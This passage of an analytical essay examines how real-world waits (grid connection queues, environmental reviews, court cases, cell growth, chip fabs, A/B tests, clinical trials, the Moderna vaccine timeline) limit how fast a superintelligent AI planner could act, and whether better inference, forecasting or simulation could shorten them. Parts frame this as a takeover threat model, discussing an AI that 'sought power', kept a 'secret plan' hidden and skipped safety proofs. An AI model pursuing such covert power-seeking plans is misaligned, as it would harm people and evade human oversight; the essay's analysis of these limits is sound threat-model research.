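New power plants can wait years to connect to the grid. A developer must ask the transmission network's operator for permission, and the operator studies how the plant would affect the network before signing an agreement. The American Public Power Association, citing figures that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released in July 2026, puts the median time from request to agreement at well over three years in 2025, and the time to commercial operation at more than five. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a slightly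 shorter median of 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

Most of the time it takes to connect a power project to the grid probably passes before the interconnection agreement is signed, though construction accounts for some of it. Withdrawals by other developers add to the delay, because when a project drops out, the grid operator may have to redo its studies for the projects behind it. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. More than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing an agreement.

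Large projects that need federal approval in the United States also face review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and the most demanding reviews end in an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of these statements. The median time for statements finished in 2024 was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Across the whole period, agencies completed 118 statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These figures run from the first public notice to the final statement, and agencies did not consistently record pauses in the work, so the data don't show how much of the 2.2 years was spent on analysis.

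After publishing a final environmental impact statement, an agency must wait at least 30 days before announcing its decision. The median wait was 2.8 months, so the rule explains only about a third of it. About 99 percent of NEPA reviews don't need a full statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Manitius, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes the lightest category of review as taking days or weeks, and the middle one as having a legal limit of one year.

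### Lawsuits and customers

How long a lawsuit takes depends heavily on what the parties choose to do. According to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, the median federal civil case that closed in the year to June 2026 took 6.9 months, but the median case that went to trial took 33.7 months to get there. The U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists 355,243 cases for the year to September 2025, of which only 1,462 (0.4 percent) ended at trial. Cases that closed without any court action took a median of 5.1 months, presumably because the two sides settled or the plaintiff gave up.

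A party that insists on a trial must wait for a judge. In June 2026, federal district courts had 847 pending cases per judgeship and had completed 15 trials per judgeship over the previous year. The median time to trial in the year to September 2025 ranged from 17.1 months in southern Florida to 62.0 months in Nevada.

Median case times can also change for reasons that have little to do with how fast courts work. The national median for civil cases was 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 and less than a third of that a year later. The 2025 figure was probably high because the court in northern Florida closed a large number of old cases. It closed 148,428 cases with a median age of 47.7 months in the year to September 2025, most of them probably from the mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs.

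Customers can take as long as courts to respond fully to a change. In *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (2020), the economists Deryugina, MacKay and Reif studied more than 250 Illinois communities that had seen large, lasting changes in electricity prices. A 10 percent change in price altered consumption by about 0.9 percent in the first six months and by about 2.7 percent two years later. A power company that measured the effect after six months would have seen only a third of the two-year effect. Households probably needed the time to change their habits and replace their appliances, and more computation by the power company would not have sped that up.

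### Cells, chips and factories

Physical processes take up most of the time in laboratory biology. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under ideal conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a billion takes about 30 doublings, which is 10 hours for *E. coli* and a month for human cells. Most experiments in molecular biology also require copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells. This takes up to a week because there are several steps, each taking between a few hours and a day.

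McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes and would reach a billion cells in under five hours. Reasoning can shorten a physical wait in this way, by finding a faster process, but this substitution does not help a researcher whose question is about human cells.

Sometimes the slow part of laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory had a project that kept failing. After six months of investigation, the laboratory discovered that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. It had results throughout that time, but none was a usable signal, because a failed experiment looks much the same whether the idea or the equipment was at fault.

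Animals are slower still. A mouse generation takes about ten weeks, with about three for gestation and seven for the newborn to reach breeding age. In the standard test of whether a drug causes cancer, researchers dose rats or mice for two years, most of their natural lives.

Making a computer chip takes about four to six months. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade group, put the time to process a silicon wafer at about 12 weeks, or up to 20 for advanced designs, plus about six weeks for packaging and testing. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, and a designer who finds an error at the end has to send the corrected design through many of them again. Factories can rush a few urgent wafers past the others, which suggests that wafers normally spend part of the 12 weeks waiting between machines.

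A new chip factory takes about two years to go from the start of construction to the start of production. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured this time for factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. VerWey attributes some of the increase to regulation, but newer factories are also larger and more complex, and the averages don't show how much each factor contributed.

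### Telling a result from chance

An online shop can change its website in seconds and see the first purchases within minutes. It may still need months to learn whether the change worked. Suppose 10 percent of visitors buy something, and the shop wants to know whether a new page would raise that to 11 percent. It shows the old page to one group of visitors and the new page to another. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

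n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the current rate and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.01, the rule gives 16 × 0.09 / 0.0001 = 14,400 people per group. If 200 people a day enter each group, the test takes 72 days.

The number 16 comes from the two error rates the shop accepts: a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect where there is none, and a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect of the size it is looking for. With 14,400 people in each group, the measured difference between the pages would typically be off by about 0.35 percentage points. A true difference of one point is nearly three times that, which is just enough to detect reliably.

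Larger effects take much less time to detect because d is squared. If the new page raised purchases to 15 percent, the shop would need 16 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 576 people per group, which would take three days. Detecting a rise to only 10.1 percent would take 1.44 million people per group and nearly 20 years.

Businesses with few customers learn slowly even from large effects. Suppose the Stockholm café served ten customers a day and wanted to test whether a different greeting raised the share who buy pastries from 10 to 15 percent. With five people a day in each group, the test would take almost four months. Detecting a rise to 11 percent would take about eight years. A smarter manager could think of better greetings but would wait just as long to confirm a small improvement.

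Very large websites can recruit 14,400 people in minutes, but they still tend to run tests for a week or two because people who shop on a Monday behave differently from people who shop on a Saturday. In their textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend at least a week. A test of whether customers renew a subscription after a year takes a year plus the time to recruit them, however many visitors the site has, unless an earlier measurement can stand in for the renewal.

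Electronic trading has perhaps the fastest feedback of any market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill found in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) that traders on the London Stock Exchange often race for the same opportunity, and that the most common margin between winner and loser is 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A trader learns almost at once whether an order went through, but needs much longer to learn whether the strategy makes money. If a strategy's average yearly profit is as large as the typical year-to-year swing in its profits, it takes four years for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a usual threshold for ruling out luck. If the average is ten times the swing, it takes about two weeks.

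Clinical trials are slow largely because researchers have to find patients and then follow them until enough have recovered, relapsed or died. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit and side effects in up to several hundred patients and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 people and takes one to four years.

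By the rule of 16, a trial of a drug that cuts the one-year risk of a heart attack from 1 percent to 0.8 percent needs 39,600 people per group, each followed for a year. A trial of a drug that cuts the risk of death from a disease from 50 percent to 25 percent needs only 64 people per group. This supports Amodei's guess that a drug that works very well could get through its trials in about a year, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will find many such drugs.

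### The waits side by side

| Activity | Typical wait | Range | Dominant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade on an electronic exchange | Microseconds | Weeks to years to know whether a strategy pays | Physical process for the trade, evidence for the strategy |
| Cell experiment | Up to a week to copy and insert DNA | 5 hours (*Vibrio*) to a month (human cells) to grow a billion cells | Physical process |
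| Online product test | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 to 72 days in the example above | Evidence |
| Mouse or rat experiment | 10 weeks per generation | Up to 2 years for a cancer test | Physical process |
| Chip production | 12 weeks per wafer | Up to 26 weeks with packaging and testing | Physical process |
| US federal civil case | Median 6.9 months to close | Median 5.1 months with no court action | Other people's choice |
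| US federal civil trial | Median 33.7 months from filing | Medians of 17 to 62 months by district | Queue |
| Clinical trial | Months (Phase 1); months to 2 years (Phase 2) | 1 to 4 years (Phase 3) | Evidence |
| Consumer response to a price change | At least 2 years | A third of the two-year effect within 6 months | Other people's choice |
| Chip factory | Average 2 years in the US | Averages of 584 to 918 days by country and decade | Physical process |
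| Environmental impact statement | Median 2.2 years | Under 1 year to 14 years | Procedure |
| US patent | Average 27.9 months | More than 3 years for the oldest cases | Queue |
| US grid connection | Median 4.8 years | About 2 to more than 5 years, depending on the period | Queue and procedure |

The last column is a judgement, because few official statistics separate working time from waiting time. By that judgement, queues and procedures account for most of the longest waits. The physical processes take less than six months, except for factory construction and the two-year cancer test.

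### The COVID-19 vaccine

The fastest large medical programme on record shows which parts of a delay can be shortened in an emergency. The American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, developed one of the first two mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. The main events all took place in 2020.

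| Date | Event | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genetic sequence | −2 |
| 13 January | NIH and Moderna settle the vaccine's design | 0 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for use in people | 25 |
| 24 February | The batch passes its quality tests and ships to NIH | 42 |
| 4 March | The FDA allows the first human trial | 51 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
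| 29 May | Phase 2 begins | 137 |
| 14 July | Researchers publish the first Phase 1 results, from 45 volunteers | 183 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 196 |
| 22 October | Phase 3 finishes recruiting about 30,000 people | 283 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first result on effectiveness | 308 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorisation | 322 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 340 |

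Once the genetic sequence was public, designing the vaccine took two days. Doing this instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the time to authorisation. But the design relied on years of earlier work on holding the relevant viral protein in the right shape, making mRNA that the body tolerates, and testing other mRNA vaccines in people. If the researchers had needed to discover all this in January 2020, thinking and experimenting would have taken up far more of the total time.

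Money and authority removed most of the usual pauses. A company normally waits for the results of one phase before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. Here the US government took on much of the financial risk, so Phase 2 began before the Phase 1 results were out, and Phase 3 began 13 days after those results were published. About 100 trial sites recruited 30,000 people in 87 days. Moderna was also making doses for the public before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, which did not speed up the trial but allowed vaccination to start within days of authorisation.

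The FDA took 18 days to decide on the application for emergency authorisation, whereas its standard review of a new medicine takes about ten months. It was faster partly because staff had followed the programme throughout and partly because an emergency authorisation has a lower standard of proof than a full licence. The FDA granted the full licence in January 2022.

The body's response did not get any faster. Volunteers had to wait 28 days between doses, and researchers counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose, so each person was in the trial for six weeks before they could contribute to the main result. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus. By 16 November, 95 people had caught it, 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine* (Baden et al., 2021) reports a final count of 185 in the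 placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group.

This effect was so large that far fewer cases would have been enough to detect it. If a vaccine does nothing, each infection is equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance that at least 19 of the first 20 fall in the placebo group is about 1 in 50,000. The autumn surge, which nobody planned, also shortened the wait for results. If the virus had been spreading half as fast, the same number of cases would have taken roughly twice as long to appear.

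By November, the wait for safety data was delaying the decision more than the wait for effectiveness data. The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their second dose, and no result on infections could shorten that. Even then, the trial could reveal only fairly common harms. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000. Doctors did not recognise that the mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, until the spring of 2021, after the vaccines had been authorised and given to millions of people.

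The 133 days between the first volunteer and the start of Phase 3 were the longest part of the programme that taking more risk could have shortened. The researchers used that time to choose a dose, check for early harm and prepare the large trial. Starting Phase 3 sooner would have exposed thousands of people to a vaccine that almost nobody had yet taken.

### Why present delays are not minimums

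A table of waiting times describes how institutions work now, and many of those times have changed a great deal even though the physical work has not. Power plants built between 2000 and 2010 took about 2.1 years to go from connection request to operation, according to PV Tech's *Nearly 1TW of renewables in US interconnection queues*. The wait rose to about 3.7 years for later plants, and then to more than five, as far more developers joined the queue.

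The wait for a patent examiner's first answer rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 months in January 2025, while the number of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 to 837,928, according to the USPTO. By contrast, the USPTO (2026) reported in March that its appeals board had cut the number of undecided appeals from a peak of 26,570 to 1,866.

Institutions sometimes openly set delays as a matter of policy. Applicants whose claims another country's patent office has already accepted can use a faster track at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), the Patent Prosecution Highway. The first answer took about 7.5 months, according to the USPTO's *Patent Prosecution Highway docketing update*. Although the applications had not become harder to examine, the office is raising this to an average of 11 months to keep it at about half the ordinary wait, according to Miller Johnson's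 *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026).

Governments can shorten procedures in the same way. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) describes emergency rules that can permit energy and mining projects in under 28 days, and a 16-day review of a timber harvest. This is the administration's own account of its success. The harvest covered 475 acres of fire-killed trees and fell under the lightest category of review, which takes only days or weeks anyway, so it is a poor comparison with the 2.2 years for a full impact statement. The White House also gives no evidence on whether the faster reviews miss damage that slower ones would have found.

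The medians also leave out people who gave up. A grid connection takes 4.8 years for plants that get built, but most proposed capacity is never built. A refusal or an unaffordable price also gives a planner feedback, and may come years before the plant would have opened.

How much a delay could shrink depends on how much of it is spent on the work itself. A patent application takes nearly 28 months to process, but the examiner spends only about 19 hours on it. With enough examiners, the process might take weeks, most of that time spent waiting for applicants to reply. But growing a billion human cells from one would still take about a month, however many people worked on it.

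## Needing fewer trials through better inference

A planner that can't shorten the wait for each trial's result can still save time by running fewer trials. The number it needs depends partly on its *prior*, which is what it believes about the outcome before it runs a trial. A planner that already has good reason to expect a result needs less new evidence to become confident of it.

### Counting tests in odds

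The saving is easiest to calculate in odds. Odds of 1 to 10 mean the planner thinks an idea is ten times as likely to be false as true. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds by the chance of getting that result if the idea is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the idea is false. If a test comes out positive 90 percent of the time when the idea is true and 9 percent of the time when it is false, each positive result multiplies the odds by 10.

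If the planner will act only at odds of 100 to 1, the number of positive tests it needs is

tests = log(required odds / starting odds) / log(multiplier per test)

If the right idea starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each test raises its odds tenfold, a planner needs five tests to bring them to 100 to 1. If the idea starts at 1 to 10, the planner needs three. When the tests run in series and each takes 60 days, the better prior saves 120 days. The actual saving is probably larger, because a planner that gives the right idea odds of 1 to 1,000 usually has many other ideas that look just as good, and it may spend several rounds testing those first.

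The 100-to-1 threshold depends on what is at stake. Acting makes sense once the odds of success exceed the loss from failure divided by the gain from success. An online shop that could lose about as much as it could gain from a new page can act at even odds, so a planner starting at 1 to 10 would need only one test. A secret plan that collapses if anyone discovers it has a much higher threshold.

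A confident prior wastes time when it is wrong. Suppose a planner gives a false idea odds of 1,000 to 1. That is already above the threshold of 100 to 1, so the planner acts without testing and finds out when the plan fails, which may take much longer than a test. If it does test, it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the truth and needs five tests to reach the threshold, as many as the planner that knew almost nothing. A planner that started at even odds would need two. Saving rounds therefore depends on having a *calibrated* prior, meaning that ideas the planner considers 90 percent likely turn out to be true about 90 percent of the time.

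Choosing better tests also saves rounds. If each positive result multiplied the odds by 100 instead of 10, the planner starting at 1 to 1,000 would need three tests instead of five. When there are many possible explanations, a good test splits them evenly. Suppose an experiment keeps failing, like the one with the leaching gasket, and each of eight parts is equally likely to be at fault. Replacing one part at a time could take seven rounds. Replacing half of the remaining suspect parts each round always finds the fault in three. A chemical analysis that identifies the contaminant might find it in one.

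### What a few observations can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a better mind could infer from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, and the roughly four million bits form a picture from a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. The senders are not very bright, and they live so slowly that the ten years between pictures are a moment to them. Humans work out the senders' physics, learn their psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet and order molecular machinery from the senders' laboratories. All this takes three of the senders' days from when they begin to speak.

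The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

The story supports a more limited conclusion than its ending suggests. After years of study, two theories of the first picture remain, and only the second picture eliminates one of them. The third requires a major revision, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as expected. A decade of brilliant thought makes the next observation easier to use but does not replace it. Choosing between the two theories takes 128 bits, or about two minutes of flickering. The humans later read the senders' physics papers and learn more from those experiments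 than the senders had. Their machinery also works on the first attempt, but whether better inference could make that possible is the point in dispute.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, analysed the webcam claim in detail. A superintelligence could infer a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift shows that it is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that its motion is accelerating. But later frames add less and less, because they mostly repeat what earlier ones showed.

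More footage of falling apples would not reveal that masses attract one another, because the attraction between apples is too weak to see. Gravity would move two 100-gram apples half a metre apart only about a nanometre each in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller), and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A superintelligence could imagine that masses attract, but it would have to suppose that an enormous mass lay off-screen, and simpler explanations would fit the video equally well. titotal adds that the post's own images of an apple and grass were computer-generated by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a viewer who became confident of relativity from them would have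 been wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would think of relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would consider relativity fairly likely. A hypothesis that it has only thought of might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 or 1 to a million. Thinking of the hypothesis is valuable, because nobody can design a test for an idea they have never had, but most of the tests would still have to be done.

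A real AI would also start with far more information than a webcam provides. It could read the physics textbooks and the results of most published experiments, and titotal accepts that it would be much less constrained. How much this helps a plan depends on whether those results already answer the particular questions the plan relies on.

### Relativity, the Higgs boson and Archimedes

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that general relativity had already accounted for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before the 1919 eclipse. Scientists gave this less weight than a new prediction because, the supplement argues, people are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes adjust a theory to fit known facts. A reasoner without those weaknesses could give old evidence full weight.

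Einstein could check his theory of gravity against old measurements of Mercury's orbit without waiting for new ones. An earlier version of the theory, from 1913, had explained less than half of the anomaly in that orbit. But astronomers had needed many decades of telescope records to find the anomaly, because it amounts to only about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Mercury also shows that an explanation can fit the old data and still be wrong. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune within about a degree of his predicted position. That success gave him good reason to explain Mercury's anomaly the same way, with a planet that became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. The relativity case shows that precise old data can replace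 a new test, but it doesn't show how often a theory that fits such data will turn out to be true.

The supplement adds that a capable civilisation could have tested relativity sooner, for example by comparing clocks on satellites, which takes less than a day once it has satellites. It also notes that the builders of the GPS satellites provided two clock settings, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so that the system would work either way. Preparing for both possibilities was cheap because only a clock setting differed, but it would cost much more if each possibility required its own factory.

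Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which was detected 48 years after it was predicted. Better reasoning from the original theory would not have removed this delay, because the theory did not give the particle's mass and somebody had to build a collider powerful enough to produce it. In the meantime, physicists used the theory in their calculations and trusted it enough to build the Large Hadron Collider largely to look for the particle. A plan that needed the theory to be roughly right could have gone ahead in the 1970s, unless it also needed the particle's mass.

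Luuk also asks why Archimedes, one of the most brilliant people in history, did not discover relativity. He answers that Archimedes lacked knowledge that took another two thousand years to accumulate. This is convincing for observations, since Archimedes had no precise planetary records and no equivalent of the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign that the Earth's motion affects the speed of light. But Luuk also lists algebraic notation and calculus as missing, and these don't require experiments. A mind with thousands of years of thinking time might have invented both. An AI built today would have the observations that Archimedes lacked, so his case is weak evidence about how many undiscovered conclusions could be drawn from them.

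Current AI may not be able to find such conclusions. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy argues, according to The Decoder, that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions but could not have invented those assumptions. If he is right, this limits today's models but not necessarily their successors.

### Learning to drive in twenty hours

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of how the real world limits the speed of AI progress. Developers improved the cars, drove them in harder conditions, collected data and improved them again. This took more than two decades because safety limited how fast they could expand each round. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, replies that teenagers pick up driving within months, although they practise only now and then,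 and that some can manage a car after no more than twenty hours at the wheel. The group argues that the cars therefore learn slowly because of their poor *data efficiency*, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of observation, and not because of a limit set by the world. It sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient than people or stop at the human level.

This is a good argument against treating twenty years as a minimum. But a teenager's training includes more than those twenty hours. New drivers have spent about sixteen years watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do, and they were born with brains that evolution had shaped for such tasks. It is fairer to compare them with an AI that has already learned a great deal about the physical world from other sources. Such an AI might need only a few hours in a car.

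Learning to drive is also easier than proving that one drives safely. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the same arithmetic as for rare vaccine side effects, a self-driving car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show, from that record alone, that it is at least as safe. A more efficient learner would become a good driver sooner, but proving it would take just as many miles. Teenagers get a licence after a short test, without such proof, and society accepts that they crash more often than older drivers. An AI that sought power and didn't care about other people's safety could also skip the proof, but rare failures could still ruin its plan.

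The AI Futures Project extends the argument to knowledge about society. It notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a sufficiently efficient learner might extract a great deal from them. Records like these could contain much of what a planner needs to know about people, but they would be less useful for predicting how people will respond to something nobody has tried yet.

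### Choosing plans that are easy to predict

*Contra EY*, a June 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against Yudkowsky that an AI could not develop radically new technology without long trial and error. The post compares fast projects that built on decades of earlier work with much slower ones that had little to build on. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Apple took 290 days to get the iPod from first designs to the shops. The Wright brothers, by contrast, needed four years to make a working aeroplane, and by the post's count it took another 23 before anyone mass-produced one. From examples like these, the post estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour.

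The 30-year figure is weak because, as one commenter points out, the historical intervals include long periods when few people were working on the problem or when they were waiting for better materials. The submarine took 63 years to go from a working prototype to sinking a warship, but testing was not continuous during that time. The intervals show how long development took with the people, money and interest available, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback delays.

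The best replies are about reducing how much a planner has to predict. One commenter points out that an AI would not need to work out chemistry from the basic laws of physics, because it could draw on the enormous number of experiments already published. The same commenter suggests using safety margins. If the energy needed to break a certain chemical bond varies by 5 percent either way for complicated reasons, a designer can supply 10 percent more than the usual amount and ignore the reasons. Others add that a designer can use only parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, avoiding, for instance, proteins that fold in ways that are hard to foresee.

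Engineers have long designed around what they can't predict. A bridge builder makes a bridge several times stronger than necessary instead of predicting its exact load each day. This weakens the argument that the world is too complicated to predict, since a plan needs to depend only on the predictable parts. But safety margins work only when excess is harmless. A drug dose 50 percent too high may be poisonous, and a bid 50 percent too high may bankrupt the bidder. There may also be no predictable design that does the job. One sceptical commenter says that chemists still have to run some fairly simple reactions in the laboratory to learn their outcomes.

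The strategy also requires the planner to know which of its predictions it can trust. Researchers have recently begun to measure this.

### How well AI predicts experiments

In *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They took 405 questions from papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data, and turned off web search. Each question described an experiment and asked for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. Human experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields.

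The 15 models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and the experts about 20 percent. These scores are low, given that about 40 percent of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options. If each of those had a single right answer, guessing them and getting everything else wrong would score 10 to 13 percent. The experts, however, could tell which questions they were likely to get right. They were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they considered very answerable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of how confident they said they were or how predictable they said the result was.

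In the odds example, a planner that is 80 percent sure has odds of 4 to 1, and two more positive tests would take it past 100 to 1. A planner that is only 5 percent sure has odds of 1 to 19 and would need four positive tests to get that far. The experts could therefore have saved rounds by testing the answerable questions lightly and the others thoroughly. The models could not have told the two kinds of question apart, so they would have been poor at picking designs that are easy to predict. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with considerably stronger ones.

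AI has done better at predicting how people behave. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and about as strongly for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. It matched or beat human forecasters. The correlations were low for field experiments, which test people in their everyday surroundings and are closer to what a planner would need. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, with weaker results on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. Those experiments came from the published literature, so the models may already have seen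 some of the results.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt ran a stricter test with newer models. She gave the models the plans that researchers had registered before their trials and asked them to predict the size of each effect. She used only trials whose results became public after a model's training data ended, and the models had no web access. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than one point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15. Using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082.

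Some errors were much larger, and these matter most to a planner that has to rely on every forecast. The mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for predicting the average of the other papers, and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the trials. In the papers where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's error fell to 0.0145.

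Such a forecast can be judged by how much data it replaces. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses an "equivalent sample size", the amount of data from a particular field that an ordinary algorithm would need to predict as well as the language model. A rough version can be calculated for Vivalt's results. A trial with n people in each of two groups has an average squared error of about 2/n in the same units, which equals 0.0145 when n is about 138. Astra's forecasts were thus about as accurate, on average, as trials with 138 people per group. If Astra could forecast the Stockholm café's experiments equally well, it would replace about four weeks of testing at five customers a day in each group. It could not replace the online shop's test with 14,400 people per group, because that test is designed to detect a much smaller effect than the forecast can.

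Vivalt's models were also better calibrated than those in *SciPredict*. She asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of the ranges did. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so a range's width partly indicated how hard the effect was to predict. The better calibration may be due to newer models, the narrower spread of likely results in economics, or the different way of asking. Whatever the cause, it suggests that poor calibration is not a general feature of AI.

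Vivalt cites a 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute for the claim that AI now outperforms humans at geopolitical forecasting. AI can do this and still be wrong often, since even skilled human forecasters are. A 70 percent forecast is little help to a planner that needs odds of 100 to 1, even if it is the best forecast available.

### Missing skill and missing information

A prediction can fail because the planner made poor use of what it knew, or because it didn't know enough to determine the answer. Better inference helps only with the first problem. Yudkowsky himself notes in *That Alien Message* that no observer, however clever, can learn anything about a quantity from an observation that has no correlation with it.

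The tests contain some evidence of both missing skill and missing information. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. It rose more when the facts included ones the models could already recall, which suggests that the models had useful knowledge but failed to apply it. Future models may well correct this lack of skill. The experts' 5 percent score on questions they judged unanswerable looks more like a result of missing information, though a better theorist might still find some of those answers.

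The results in economics are harder to interpret. On the trials published since May 2026, the mean squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.023 for GPT-5.5, and only slightly further, to 0.021, for the much more capable Astra. Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when the registered plan was longer. Both findings would make sense if the models were getting close to the limit of what they could predict from the plans, but with 21 papers the differences between models could also be due to chance.

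Some information can't be learned from documents. A rival's lowest acceptable price may exist only in the rival's head. Other facts don't exist yet, such as the ruling of a judge who has not been assigned to the case, or the choice of a customer who has not heard of the product. The best possible forecaster can give accurate odds on these but can't be certain of them. If a judge is equally likely to rule either way given everything anyone can know, even a superintelligence will predict the ruling wrongly half the time.

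These uncertainties compound in a long plan. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent predictions, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. If the planner never checks along the way, the plan works only about 35 percent of the time. If each prediction has a 99 percent chance of being right, the plan works about 90 percent of the time. Neither the experts nor the models in these studies came close to 99 percent accuracy, even on the questions they found easiest.

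A planner can often avoid depending on a fact it can't infer. If it can't predict a rival's price, for example, it can ask the rival, which takes a day instead of a year. It can also sign a contract that fixes the price in advance, or choose a plan that works at any price. A superhuman AI would probably be very good at finding such plans. How often it still had to wait for feedback would then depend less on how well it predicts the world in general than on whether any plan for reaching its goal avoids the unpredictable parts.

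## Replacing real trials with simulated ones

A planner can test a plan in a simulation and get the result as soon as the computer finishes. If each simulated trial takes a minute, the planner can run 1,440 a day, compared with about six a year when each real trial takes 60 days. Kelly objected that somebody has to check each simulation against the real process, which takes as long as the process itself. But one set of checks can serve many plans. A carmaker that has crashed enough real cars to trust its crash model can test thousands of designs on a computer, as long as they resemble the cars it crashed.

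### What a simulation needs

To predict how a plan will turn out, a simulation needs the rules that govern the system, a measured starting state, and enough computing power to work out what follows. Its makers also need a way to check its results against reality. Chess meets all these conditions. The rules fit on a page, every game starts from the same position, a computer can play a game in seconds, and a checkmate found on a computer is also a checkmate on a physical board.

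Most ambitious plans fail at least one of them. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A war game would have to start from the positions of Taiwan's troops, any weapons China doesn't know about, and morale on both sides. An AI can't deduce these from first principles, and China can't stage practice invasions to check the model.

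The physics of rockets is much better understood, but nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide which details to leave out. If they forget when designing the rocket that fuel sloshes in its tank, they will probably forget it when they write the simulator too.

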